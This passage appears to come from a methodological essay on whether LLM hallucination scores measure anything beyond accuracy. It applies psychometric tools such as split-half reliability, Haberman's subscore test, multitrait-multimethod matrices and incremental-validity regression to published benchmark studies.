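Spearman's correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. This is reasonable when accuracy and the hallucination score come from different benchmarks, but false when accuracy and error share come from the same questions, because a question that a model gets right by luck can't also count as wrong. The sampling errors in c and w have the same correlation as correct and wrong grades across one model's answers. The formula in the previous section gives a correlation of −0.82 for a model with 50% correct and 40% wrong answers.

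The effect can be severe on a short test. For example, a large group of models might average 50% correct and 40% wrong, with true accuracies and true error shares that are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 5 points. On a test of 100 questions, the linked sampling errors alone would produce a correlation of about −0.40. Each measure would have a reliability of about 0.5, so the standard correction for unreliability would double the correlation to about −0.80, and a researcher would conclude that two unrelated properties were nearly the same.

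On 4,326 questions, the same models would show a correlation of only −0.02. The problem mainly affects small benchmarks, groups of similar models, and results for single topics. AA-Omniscience, for example, has about 140 questions per topic.

Sampling errors in the wrong-given-attempted rate correlate even more strongly with those in accuracy, at about −0.94 for the same model. Errors in the conditional rate don't correlate with those in accuracy, because the expected share of wrong answers among the questions a model misses doesn't depend on how many it happened to miss.

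Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran into linked errors of this kind in a comparison across questions. They put thousands of made-up words in front of benchmark questions, measured how much each model's success rate changed, and checked whether the changes were larger on questions where the model had already been inconsistent. The correlation was 0.66 when they calculated both quantities from the same runs and 0.21 when they used separate runs for each. Some of the drop may have come from using fewer runs for each quantity, which makes both noisier, but much of the original correlation evidently came from random error that the two quantities shared.

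### Splitting the questions in half

The remedy is to take the two scores from different questions:

1. Divide the questions at random into halves A and B, using the same division for every model. Keep near-duplicate questions in the same half, so that luck on one can't leak into the other.
2. For each model, calculate accuracy and the hallucination score on each half.
3. Across models, correlate accuracy on A with the hallucination score on B, then accuracy on B with the hallucination score on A, and average the two.
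4. Correlate accuracy on A with accuracy on B, and do the same for the hallucination score. These are the split-half reliabilities.
5. Divide the result of step 3 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.
6. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

In the example with 100 questions, accuracy on one half would be unrelated to error share on the other, so the corrected correlation would be about zero, as it should be.

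Researchers often adjust split-half reliabilities upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which estimates the reliability of the full test from the correlation between its halves. That would be a mistake in step 5, because the correlation from step 3 also comes from half-length tests. In the same example, the adjustment would turn a true correlation of 0.60 into 0.40. It is appropriate when the only goal is to estimate the reliability of the whole test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports adjusted reliabilities of 0.927 to 0.995 for a questionnaire given to language models, and cautions that they show stability for those 25 models, not for a new sample.

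The method requires each model's grade on each question, which developers seldom publish. Desai and colleagues have released such data for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. OpenAI's table for SimpleQA gives only totals, but the noise for its first five models is small enough to estimate without splitting the questions. The part of their error shares that accuracy leaves unexplained comes mostly from differences in abstention. For example, gpt-5-main abstained on 7% of questions, while o3 abstained on almost none. If OpenAI used the full set, that 7% is about 300 questions, with a standard error of 0.4 points. By this kind of calculation, well over 90% of the unexplained part would recur on new questions of the same type, although that part is only 4% of the variance in error shares.

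### Haberman's added-value test

Educational testers have a similar problem with subscores, the separate marks that many exams report for parts such as mathematics or science. Candidates and schools want them, but they often correlate strongly with the total score. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the candidate's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a candidate would get on that part over many comparable tests.

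A total score can predict someone's true science score better than a science score can. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, show this with an exam for primary school teachers. They divided its mathematics and science questions into short forms of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. Science scores on one form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on another, but at 0.50 with the other form's combined mathematics and science score. Ten questions gave such a noisy science score that adding the mathematics questions improved the prediction.

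The test compares the share of variance in true subscores that the observed subscore predicts with the share that the observed total predicts. The first share is the subscore's reliability. The second is the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the total's reliability. On the full teachers' exam, with 30 questions per subject, only the mathematics subscore passed.

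| Subscore | Predicted by the subscore | Predicted by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

To apply the test to language models, put the hallucination score in place of the subscore and accuracy in place of the total. If ρ is the noise-corrected correlation, the hallucination score has added value when

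R_h > ρ²R_c.

When the two scores come from different questions, this simplifies to R_h > |r|, so the hallucination score's reliability must exceed the size of its correlation with accuracy. The first invented score fails because its reliability is 0.80 and its correlation is 0.85. Accuracy predicts 90% of the variance in the score's true values, while the measured score predicts only 80%. The second passes, with a reliability of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.95.

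When both scores come from the same questions, splitting the questions into halves A and B gives a direct test. If the part accuracy leaves unexplained is signal, the hallucination score on half A should predict the hallucination score on half B better than accuracy on half A does. If models never abstain, the share of wrong answers is 1 minus accuracy, so it predicts no better than accuracy does and adds no information.

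This test can be applied to two scores from the earlier discussion of general capability. HaluEval's dialogue task, which has an 89.2% correlation with general capability, would need a reliability above about 0.89 to pass, and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, at 81.2%, would need about 0.81. (Both correlations are between ranks, so these thresholds are approximate.) TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so its standard error is at most 1.75 points. It should reach the required reliability if the models' scores have a standard deviation above about 4 points, which is likely for models of such different sizes. If so, TruthfulQA measures something stable that general capability doesn't predict, although that could be familiarity with the particular misconceptions in its questions.

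### How often subscores pass

Most exam subscores don't have added value. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, surveyed 25 exams in use and found 16 with no subscore that had added value, though several of those exams reported subscores. In the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some subscores had added value. Sinharay concludes from these and simulated data that subscores must meet strict standards of reliability and correlation. In the simulations, they needed about 20 questions each and a noise-corrected correlation with one another below about 0.85.

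A subscore can fail even with many questions. One reading exam for ten-year-olds had a 55-question subscore for the meaning of words and phrases, with a reliability of 0.85. It failed because the total score predicted 87% of the variance in the subscore's true values, slightly more than the 85% predicted by the subscore itself. *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* (Gorney and Sinharay, 2024) found that subscores have added value more often when questions have more than two possible marks.

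The survey is a useful warning against assuming that a separately named score must be informative, but its pass rate probably doesn't carry over to language models. Benchmarks often have thousands of questions, and models differ from one another a great deal, so reliabilities can be far higher than in most exams, which makes the test easier to pass. At a reliability of 0.99, a score passes even if its correlation with accuracy is 0.98. Passing then shows only that the unexplained part isn't mostly noise, and that part may still be too small to matter. Failing is more informative, because it means a buyer could estimate what the score measures better from accuracy than from the score itself.

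A buyer can also combine the hallucination rate with accuracy. In every subject on the teachers' exam, a weighted average of subscore and total predicted more of the variance in true subscores (79% to 87%) than either did alone. For a small hallucination benchmark, a combined estimate would probably be better than the published rate, but harder to explain.

### Errors made by the grader

All of this assumes the grades are right. For most of these benchmarks, another language model assigns them, and its mistakes can affect the scores in two different ways.

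In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the automatic grader disagreed with the majority of human raters on 3.8% of its pass-or-fail verdicts. That rate would produce about 164 mistakes on a benchmark the size of SimpleQA. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt a model, most would cancel out and its score would move by about 0.3 points, compared with 3.8 points if they all went in the same direction.

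Graders of short factual answers often do well on average. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with two people on 400 short answers and finds that the model disagreed with the people no more than the two people disagreed with each other. The model also didn't seem to favour its own answers, which is reassuring for AA-Omniscience, where a version of the same model grades the answers.

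But a grader's mistakes can be mostly of one kind. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and missed fewer than one in 200 of the false ones. At least nine in ten of its mistakes must have been true answers that it marked as false. The researchers had already discarded answers that the grader first called hallucinated and then called factual on a second check, so an even larger share of its original mistakes may have been of this kind.

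Grading bias is harmful when it varies from model to model, because a bias shared equally by every model shifts all the scores together and leaves the correlation unchanged. In the Korean benchmark *KoSimpleQA* (2025), for example, a grader using the original SimpleQA instructions often marked irrelevant or garbled answers as "not attempted" when they should have counted as wrong. For one reasoning model, the grader agreed with human experts on only 75% of the decisions between those two grades, and on 98% after the researchers rewrote the instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* also identifies kinds of reply that the original grader inconsistently classified as attempted or not attempted.

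These mistakes turn wrong answers into abstentions without changing accuracy. A model that often gives garbled answers would have a misleadingly low error share every time the benchmark was run. Splitting the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader would make the same kind of mistake on both halves. The grader's consistent bias counts as reliable variance, so it can help a hallucination score pass Haberman's test.

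Desai and colleagues found signs that grading methods consistently affect how models rank. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Part of this effect may come from the task, since benchmarks graded this way ask for free-form answers. The result is still a reason to doubt that the part accuracy leaves unexplained is meaningful just because it is stable.

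Researchers can check for grader bias by having people grade a sample of each model's answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines a grader's bias as the hallucination rate from its labels minus the rate from human labels on the same answers, which can be calculated separately for each model. Using different graders for the two halves of the questions takes less work. Bias specific to one grader would then lower the split-half reliability, but this check would miss mistakes that both graders make.

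### Corrected correlations with few models

The main objection to all these corrections is that they require more models than most researchers have. If the first invented score's correlation of 0.85 came from ten models, its 95% interval would be 0.47 to 0.96. Dividing both ends by √(0.90 × 0.80) gives 0.56 to 1.14, so the score could be fully redundant with accuracy or substantially different from it. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the two reliabilities as known when they are also correlations over the same ten models.

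A corrected correlation can come out above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, usually because an estimate of reliability is too low. Sinharay and colleagues conclude in such cases that the subscore has no added value. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the correction to human questionnaire data, caps values at ±1. Either approach is reasonable with thousands of exam candidates. With ten models, a corrected value of 1.1 is weak evidence of redundancy, and capping it at 1.0 hides how uncertain it is.

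Haberman's test has the same weakness. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that it uses sample estimates without allowing for sampling error. Sinharay (2019) showed how to add significance tests and applied them to data from two exams. For language models, it is simpler to bootstrap the comparison between halves by resampling model families. If the hallucination score's advantage over accuracy often disappears in the resamples, we can't tell from these models whether the score has added value.

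## Whether the score agrees with other hallucination measures more than with accuracy

A hallucination score can stay consistent on new questions and still reflect a quirk of its grader or format. To show that it measures hallucination, its makers have to compare it with other hallucination measures. It should agree with those measures, and more closely than it agrees with accuracy.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

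The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to make this comparison in 1959. In their multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers measure each of at least two properties by at least two methods, then correlate every score with every other. In an invented example, the properties are accuracy and hallucination. One method uses short factual questions with reference answers, and the other uses long answers that a second language model judges. Higher is better on all four scores, so a high hallucination score means few hallucinations.

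| | Accuracy, short | Hallucination, short | Accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, short | 0.70 | | |
| Accuracy, long | 0.80 | 0.50 | |
| Hallucination, long | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The 0.60 in the bottom row tests convergent validity, because the two scores are meant to measure the same property by different methods. It should be well above zero and should also exceed 0.50 and 0.45, the correlations between hallucination by one method and accuracy by the other. It exceeds both, though not by much, so the two hallucination scores seem to share something with each other that they don't share with accuracy.

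The harder comparison is with 0.70 and 0.75, the correlations between hallucination and accuracy within one test. Hallucination fails it because each hallucination score correlates more strongly with the accuracy score from its own test than with the other hallucination score. The choice of test therefore affects the ranking of models more than the choice of property does. Accuracy passes because the correlation between its two scores, 0.80, is the highest in the table.

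OpenAI's correlation of −0.98 between accuracy and error share belongs in the same position as the 0.70, since both scores come from one test. Without the other cells, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the property and how much from the test. (In that case the two scores also share their counts, which makes the comparison harder still.)

Researchers should correct the cells for reliability before comparing them, since a short hallucination benchmark may fail only because it is noisy.

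### Agreement among 48 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in September 2026. Existing benchmarks weren't designed to pair every property with every method, so the team couldn't fill in a complete matrix. Instead, they grouped benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and asked whether benchmarks agree more within a group than across groups.

They started with 56 benchmarks: 17 covering four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covering seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. They ran 53 chat models from 31 families on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Then they dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which the scores depended too much on following a required output format. One of these last four, bAbI, required one-word answers, but 52 of its questions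 needed two words, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

The analysis of the remaining 48 benchmarks used Spearman correlations between model rankings. Its intervals came from resampling whole model families, since related models aren't independent evidence. Capability benchmarks correlated more strongly with others in their group than safety benchmarks did, by 0.29 on average. But with summarization left out, the average correlation between capability groups was the same as the average within them, to two decimal places, so a ranking of models on "reasoning" was no closer to another reasoning ranking than to a ranking on "knowledge".

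Declining harmful requests raises a model's score on refusal benchmarks, and declining harmless ones lowers its score on over-refusal benchmarks. The average correlation between the two scores was −0.42. A hallucination score also needs to be paired with a measure of unnecessary refusals, because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining questions it could have answered.

### One latent trait or two

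Rankings use only one number per model and benchmark, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They used a simple model from educational testing, in which the probability that model m gets question i right is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m − b_i))).

Here b_i is the difficulty of the question and θ_m is the model's latent trait, an estimated level of whatever the test measures. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version with a single θ per model and another with a separate θ for each benchmark. They left 20% of the answers out of the fitting and checked which version predicted the hidden answers better.

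They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the second version has a clearly higher AUC, a model's standing on one benchmark doesn't predict its standing on the other well enough.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from two traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
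| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

A second trait helped no more for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. It helped about three times as much for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark as for two refusal benchmarks.

However, part of the 0.062 gain may come from one trait, readiness to refuse, which raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. With a single θ, a model that does well on one benchmark is expected to do well on the other, so two benchmarks that measure the same trait in opposite directions will seem to need a second θ. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason before comparing them with capability, but they mention no such reversal for over-refusal.

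Anyone running this test on a hallucination score should first check whether it rises or falls with accuracy, then code each answer 1 or 0, for example 1 for no hallucination. For a conditional hallucination rate, correctly answered questions must be left blank because the rate excludes them. The hallucination and accuracy codes should come from different questions, or one will partly determine the other.

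No benchmark in the set has hallucination as its concept. The set includes the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but Desai and colleagues classify it under knowledge, following HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks. It is one of the four knowledge benchmarks in the latent-trait test, so it is in three of the six pairs behind the average gain of 0.002. That fits its strong correlation with general capability in the safetywashing results.

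The released answers can't easily fill the gap. The multiple-choice prompts told models to reply only with a letter, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the scores are little help in measuring abstention. The scores can still serve as the accuracy measure in a comparison. Desai and colleagues suggest that the makers of a new benchmark run it on some of the same 53 models, which would take much less GPU time than the 1,050 hours needed to repeat the full set.

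### Whether format matters more than concept

Shared grading by a language model predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does. Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension or refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format (multiple choice, free response matched to a reference, or free response graded by a language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

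This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every benchmark in the comparison that a language model graded was also a refusal benchmark. We can therefore hardly tell whether the grading method or the topic explains the result. Only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, used another format. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but a single benchmark is limited evidence.

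The bias benchmarks give a cleaner comparison, because several of them report separate scores for race and gender. Two scores from the same benchmark, such as BBQ's for race and gender, correlated more strongly than two scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. A hallucination score could have the same problem, so agreement between two sets of questions from one benchmark is poor evidence that the score measures hallucination.

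### The relabelling test

Desai and colleagues ask whether another label would fit a single benchmark better. They applied this question to BBQ's accuracy score, which developers often report as their only measure of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

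BBQ accuracy did correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.23. The same test can be run on a hallucination score:

1. Choose several accuracy benchmarks and at least two other hallucination benchmarks. None should share questions with the score under test.
2. Run the same models on all of them.
3. Calculate the score's Spearman correlation with each benchmark and ignore the signs.
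4. Average the correlations with the accuracy benchmarks, and subtract the average for the other hallucination benchmarks.
5. Repeat the calculation on resampled model families to get an interval. Desai and colleagues used 5,000 resamples.

Suppose the score correlates at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 with three accuracy benchmarks, and at 0.60 and 0.50 with two hallucination benchmarks. Subtracting the average hallucination correlation from the average accuracy correlation gives 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. A positive result means the score correlates more strongly with accuracy than with the other hallucination measures.

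Ignoring the signs of the correlations makes sense for accuracy but not for the other hallucination benchmarks. Over the seven OpenAI models in the first section, the conditional hallucination rate and the share of attempted answers that are wrong correlate at −0.30. Ignoring the sign would count this as agreement, even though the two scores tend to rank models in opposite orders. It would be better to set every hallucination score so that higher means fewer hallucinations, and to keep the signs when averaging the correlations with the other hallucination benchmarks.

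The test also favours whichever group of benchmarks is more reliable. Bias benchmarks agreed poorly with one another, so BBQ had little to agree with in its own group, and the same may be true of hallucination benchmarks. But the test doesn't group every benchmark with capability. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, scored between −0.62 and −0.52 against the three capability concepts that Desai and colleagues tried, so it clearly belonged with its own group.

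### How far hallucination measures agree

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on hallucination itself by testing how well 14 models detect it. Most of its benchmark, HaluCheck, consists of true passages and records of AI agents at work in which language models have planted errors, such as a wrong date or an invented tool setting. To check that planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones, the paper also tests the same models on 400 texts and 693 agent records from collections of natural hallucinations. The table gives Pearson's r between the models' results on the planted and natural sets.

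| Score | Chinese text | English text | English agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of detection | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Share of hallucinations caught | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| How often the model declined to judge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

For text, the two kinds of test rank models in much the same way. For agent records, accuracy on one barely correlates with accuracy on the other (0.17, with an interval of −0.40 to 0.64 across 14 models), although models that catch a larger share of hallucinations on one also tend to do so on the other. That may reflect how readily they flag hallucinations rather than skill, since a model can catch more just by flagging more often. There was also little difference in skill to detect, because 13 of the 14 models scored between 66% and 72% on the planted English records.

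Qiu and colleagues conclude that HaluCheck is a useful proxy for natural hallucinations. That seems right for text, but not yet for agents.

They also compared how well models detect hallucinations with how often they produce them, which is closer to what most hallucination scores measure. The models wrote descriptions of people, places and things from Chinese Wikipedia, and an automatic method called FactScore split each description into single claims and checked them. Models with fewer false claims were better at locating planted errors in Chinese text, with a correlation of 0.83.

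A correlation of 0.83 between such different tasks is impressive by the standard of convergent validity, but Qiu and colleagues think it mainly reflects the models' memory for facts, which both tasks rely on. Ordinary accuracy relies on it too, so without accuracy scores for the same models, we can't tell from the correlation whether the two tasks share anything beyond knowledge.

Their published results allow a small comparison similar to the matrix. Models could answer "uncertain" on both real passages and descriptions of made-up entities. The rank correlations below are over the 14 models, with detection accuracy taken from the Chinese passages so that the scores don't share answers.

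| Scores compared | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| "Uncertain" on real passages and on made-up entities (both English) | 0.48 |
| "Uncertain" on real passages (English) and detection accuracy (Chinese) | 0.07 |
| "Uncertain" on made-up entities (English) and detection accuracy (Chinese) | 0.32 |

This order is consistent with readiness to admit uncertainty being a separate property. But the interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.10 to 0.81, and both uncertainty rates come from the same prompt. GPT-5 Mini also breaks the pattern. It expressed uncertainty about 56% of the real passages but only 7% of the made-up entities, and without it the first correlation would be 0.77.

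### Removing general capability

If two hallucination scores agree only because both rise with general capability, their agreement should vanish among equally capable models. A partial correlation estimates what would be left. For scores A and B and a capability score g, it is

(r_AB − r_Ag × r_Bg) / √((1 − r_Ag²)(1 − r_Bg²)).

The result depends heavily on how strongly the scores correlate with capability. If FactScore and error location each had a correlation of 0.8 with capability, controlling for capability would lower the correlation between them from 0.83 to about 0.5. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with capability, it would fall to about 0.1.

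Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't account for a dominant general ability, which could explain why capability concepts were so hard to tell apart. They suggest removing the first principal component, the dimension along which models differ most, from every benchmark before calculating the correlations.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that one dimension dominates because of model size. Psychologists use factor models to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. These models ignore the test-taker's size, which is reasonable for people. But a language model's size predicts its performance so well that the abilities factor models infer are largely a proxy for its number of parameters. The same is true of the first principal component.

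Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" as a fix. It assumes that a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Kearns reports that it fits results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, better than an ordinary factor model does after allowing for complexity. It also predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size but ignore measurement error.

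For a hallucination score, this would mean controlling for model size directly instead of removing what all the benchmarks have in common. Two hallucination scores could then share a capability that is related to knowledge but still counted separately from it. This is hard to do for the leading closed models because their developers don't publish model sizes.

Removing the first component can also remove real signal. If training that gives models more facts also makes them better at recognising what they don't know, the component will contain part of that awareness. A good measure of awareness may then appear to add no information once the component is removed. The correlation with capability can't show whether this has happened, because a score that measured only knowledge would have the same correlation.

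Subtracting capability can also make two hallucination scores seem to disagree when the set of benchmarks is small. If k benchmarks all correlate equally with each other, the first component is their average, and after it is subtracted, what remains of any two benchmarks correlates at −1/(k − 1). That is −0.02 for 48 benchmarks but −0.25 for five. Calculating capability from separate benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Researchers would do best to publish the agreement between hallucination scores both before and after removing capability, because the answer lies between the two figures.

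### If hallucination is several properties

A defender of a hallucination score can object that these tests assume different kinds of hallucination occur together. "Hallucination" may cover inventing a citation, misreading a document and stating a false date with confidence, and a model could be prone to one of these and not the others. Weak agreement between measures might then be a correct finding about models rather than a fault in the measures.

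Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found evidence for this in detector scores. They tested three statistics of a model's internal activity while it reads a reply. The hidden score and matrix entropy describe how spread out the model's representations of the words are, and the attention score describes how much each word attends to itself. They used templates to write replies about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, gave the replies different faults, and fed them to Llama 3.1 8B.

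The table shows how well each statistic separated faulty replies from correct ones across all three subjects. An entry of 1 means the statistic was always higher for faulty replies, 0.5 means it did no better than chance, and 0 means it was always lower for faulty replies.

| Statistic | Wrong number | Irrelevant reply | Incoherent reply | Reply cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
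| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Matrix entropy flags incoherent replies almost perfectly, while the other two detectors give those replies lower values than correct ones. A developer who chose a detector by testing it on one kind of reply could therefore get the opposite result on another kind. Yeats and colleagues also count correct answers hedged with "probably" or "maybe" as hallucinations. Yona and colleagues would not count these, because they want to reserve the word for confident errors.

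But some weak agreement is a fault in the measures. All three statistics detected wrong numbers poorly across subjects, though the hidden score and matrix entropy both reached 0.92 on multiplication alone, because the statistics varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each reply with six copies in which they had changed the number. All three statistics then detected even the smallest errors well, with the hidden score and matrix entropy reaching 0.96 and the attention score 0.89.

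These results are limited evidence about hallucination scores in general. They come from one model and replies it didn't write, they compare replies rather than models, and each figure in the table is the best result from any of the model's 32 layers.

A score can also combine different properties on purpose. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. A hallucination index could do the same for invented citations, misread documents and false dates, and low correlations among these parts wouldn't count against it. But its developers would have to say that it is a composite and justify the weights. They also couldn't present one part, such as errors on short questions, as a measure of the whole.

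Authors who intend a metric to measure a single property have to say which one. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends specifying the property before building the benchmark. A nomological network maps how a property should relate to other properties and to particular tasks. On this view, which goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, those relations give the property its meaning.

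The correlations to expect from a hallucination score depend on what hallucination means. If it means the false statements that users receive, the score should improve as models learn more facts, and a strong correlation with accuracy supports the score. If it means a model's failure to recognise the limits of its knowledge, the score should agree with calibration and with abstention on unanswerable questions, and depend much less on accuracy. The same correlation of −0.98 would then count against the score. Authors who don't choose a definition in advance can interpret either a strong or a weak correlation with accuracy as support for their score.

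When scores don't match the map, either the benchmark or the map may be wrong. Freiesleben thinks we should usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. Changing the map instead is legitimate, but it changes what "hallucination" means, so earlier results may no longer be about the same thing.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78% define what they measure, but almost half of those definitions are of contested concepts. About 53% offer some evidence that they measure what they claim to, including arguments such as the use of realistic tasks. Only 35% include a comparison with the results of benchmarks for similar concepts. If hallucination benchmarks are typical, about two in three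 lack the comparison needed to fill the 0.60 cell of the matrix.

Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmark makers separately test any knowledge a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjust the scores accordingly. For a hallucination score meant to capture a model's awareness of the limits of its knowledge, that would mean first testing which facts each model can recall, then examining how it responds to the questions it can't answer.

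## Whether the score predicts outcomes that accuracy misses

A hallucination score could agree with every other hallucination score and still not help predict what happens when people use a model. A test of incremental validity measures whether adding the score to accuracy predicts those outcomes better than accuracy alone.

### Setting up the test

The outcome should be measured on different answers from the ones that produced either score, because shared answers could create a correlation through arithmetic alone. It could be the errors users report, the false citations lawyers find in a model's drafts, or an agent's failures in deployed work. All of these are imperfect measures; users, for example, report only the errors they notice, and they may bring harder questions to a model they trust more. If one language model grades both the benchmark and the outcome, its biases can affect both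 and make the benchmark appear to predict the outcome.

With an outcome y for each model, researchers fit two equations to some of the models:

y = a₁ + b₁ × accuracy

y = a₂ + b₂ × accuracy + d × hallucination score

They then use both equations to predict y for models left out of the fitting. The gain is the extra share of the variance in y that the second equation explains.

If the hallucination score is the share of the same questions that the model answers wrongly, adding it to accuracy as a predictor is equivalent to adding the abstention rate. The test then shows whether a model's tendency to decline benchmark questions helps predict what happens in use.

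### A gain from measuring one trait twice

A gain in prediction from adding the score to accuracy is easy to misread. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation between them. But when the only measure of temperature was people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, ice cream sales still had a significant relationship with deaths after controlling for the ratings in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each. The ratings capture only part of the effect of temperature, so ice cream sales still predict some of the rest.

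The same thing can happen with accuracy and hallucination. Suppose accuracy and a reversed hallucination score both measure the same trait, such as how many facts a model knows. Each has a reliability of 0.8, their errors are unrelated, and the trait correlates at 0.7 with the outcome. Each score then correlates at 0.626 (0.7 × √0.8) with the outcome and at 0.8 with the other score. Accuracy alone explains 39% (0.626²) of the variance in the outcome.

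With both scores in the equation, each gets a standardised weight of

0.626 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.35.

A rise of one standard deviation in either score, with the other held fixed, raises the predicted outcome by 0.35 standard deviations. The hallucination score gets as much weight as accuracy even though both measure the same trait. It improves the prediction only because the errors in two noisy measures partly cancel. Together the scores explain 44% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 49% for a perfect measure of the trait.

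More data makes this false evidence for a second trait look stronger. Here is roughly how often the gain would be significant at the 5% level:

| Models | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | 19% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 200 | 97% |

Westfall and Yarkoni found that the problem is usually worst when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Very noisy scores rarely produce a significant result, and a first score with almost no noise leaves little of the trait's effect for a second score to explain.

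Testing the equations on new models doesn't show that hallucination is a different property from accuracy, because two noisy measures of the same property also predict better than one. A buyer who only wants a forecast can still use both scores.

### Telling a new property from a second measurement

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each score as a true value plus error and estimate the relationships between the true values. The idea can be shown with three correlations: r_hy between the hallucination score and the outcome, r_cy between accuracy and the outcome, and r_ch between the two scores. Ordinary regression gives the hallucination score a weight of zero only if

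r_hy − r_ch × r_cy = 0.

Allowing for noise in accuracy, the condition becomes

r_hy − r_ch × r_cy / R_c = 0,

where R_c is the reliability of accuracy. In the example, the left side of the first equation is 0.626 − 0.8 × 0.626, or 0.125, which looks like a separate contribution. The left side of the second is exactly zero. (Scores from one benchmark should again come from different halves of its questions.)

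The result depends on assuming the correct reliability. If a researcher assumed 0.9 instead of 0.8, a false contribution of 0.07 would remain. When there is no good estimate, Westfall and Yarkoni advise trying a range of values. In data on 604 people, an honesty and humility scale predicted drug use beyond five other personality traits only if the scales' reliability was at least 0.78. Their estimated reliability averaged 0.74, so the evidence was weak at best.

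*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes an objection from the psychologists Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh. They argue that correcting a correlation for measurement error assumes that the test measures the intended property, which is what the correlation was supposed to show. If a hallucination score improves predictions beyond accuracy alone after this correction, that is evidence of some stable difference between models that accuracy misses, but the difference could still be a quirk of the grader.

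The correction also needs a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a noiseless new score that overlapped heavily with the existing one. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with the outcome required about 80 observations if the existing score was noiseless and 180 if its reliability was 0.8. A partial correlation of 0.1 required 800 and 1,600. Desai and colleagues' collection, which is large for this field, has 53 models.

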